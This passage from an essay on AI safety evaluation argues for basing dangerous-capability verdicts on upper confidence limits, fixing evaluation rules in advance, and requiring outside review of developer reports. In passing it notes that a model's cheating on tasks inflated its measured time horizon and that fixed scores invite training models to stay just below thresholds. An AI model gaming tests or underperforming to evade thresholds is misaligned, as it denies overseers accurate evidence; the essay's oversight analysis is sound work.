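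The case for using the upper limit is strong when the possible harm is severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A false alarm usually leads to a delay or stricter safeguards. Both have drawbacks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-5.6 safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, but the company can loosen safeguards later.

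Basing the verdict on the upper limit also gives developers a better incentive, because they have to test a model more to clear it. An agent that never succeeds would need 29 attempts to get its upper limit below 10% (author's calculation). If the verdict depended on the lower limit, a developer could keep a dangerous model below the threshold by testing it very little.

An upper limit still covers only the uncertainty included in the calculation, so it doesn't protect against poor elicitation or unrealistic tasks. That is why the EU's code asks for a margin on top of it. An upper limit can also be too high to rule anything out, as with Opus 4.6. The right remedy is better data, and until evaluators have it, "we can't tell" is a more accurate verdict than "safe".

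Evaluators should also avoid building the same caution into a verdict several times without noticing. If an agent fails all 20 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is 14% per attempt. The upper limit on its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is then 78% (author's calculation), which is correct as a limit but a poor description of an agent that has never succeeded. METR's 2025 forecast combined an extreme percentile, an assumed head start for OpenAI and the 50% time horizon instead of the shorter 80% one. The model passed despite these cautious choices, which made the verdict stronger. If it had failed, METR would have had to work out which assumption was responsible.

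### Fixing the statistic in advance

A developer that chooses its statistic after seeing the results can often get the verdict it wants. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, and five equally reasonable analyses each have a 50% chance of putting it below. If the analyses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one puts it below (author's calculation). Real analyses share data, so the chance is lower, but METR's results for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices, and a developer free to pick from that range could defend either verdict.

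To prevent this, a developer can write down its rule before testing. The rule would have to cover the tasks, the scaffold, the token cap, the number of runs, the treatment of cheating, the statistic, the threshold and the confidence limit. Each of these can change a verdict by itself. Changing only the treatment of cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270.

Rules set in advance are most useful when outsiders can check whether the developer followed them. OpenAI kept its biology thresholds for gpt-oss private, so nobody outside the company could confirm that it had followed them. If a developer fears that publishing its rule would help attackers, it could deposit the rule with an outside evaluator instead.

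The rule also has to be stable, because a threshold offers little protection if a company can revise it just before a model crosses it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its list of changes shows that the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such revisions may be improvements, since a company should correct a threshold that it comes to see as badly drawn. One solution is to apply a revised rule only to models whose testing has not yet begun.

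A developer can also commit to the wrong statistic. For example, using pass^10 for a threat in which attackers can retry would consistently produce the wrong verdict. The developer therefore has to define the threat model before choosing the statistic.

### Room for judgement

Anthropic argues in its policy that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong overall argument instead. METR's experience gives this view some support. Within months, the leading models became too capable for METR's task suite to measure well, and METR set aside its own time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as unreliable. If a framework had required METR to compare one of those time horizons with a threshold, the result would have been precise but close to meaningless.

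People can also take account of evidence that no rule anticipated, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. A fixed score also gives a developer a reason to train its models to stay just below it, and a broad argument is harder to evade in this way.

Anthropic has become more flexible both in how it measures capabilities and in how it responds to the results, but these are separate choices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. An earlier, 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid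 slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the automatic trigger with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in a unilateral commitment while competitors raced ahead. That concern about competition is no reason to avoid naming a statistic, since a company can measure itself by a strict rule and still decide how to respond.

The main objection to relying on judgement is that it leaves the decision to the developer, which has the most to lose from a finding of danger and controls much of the evidence. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows the value of a second opinion, because it accepted the report's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning.

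Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is above the threshold for automated research. This requirement is partly circular, because if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is just below the threshold, it avoids the review most likely to correct the mistake, unless the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic could close this gap with a numerical trigger, such as committing to an outside review whenever the upper limit on its pace of progress exceeds 2. Its experts could still argue that the model is below the threshold, but they would have to persuade someone outside the company.
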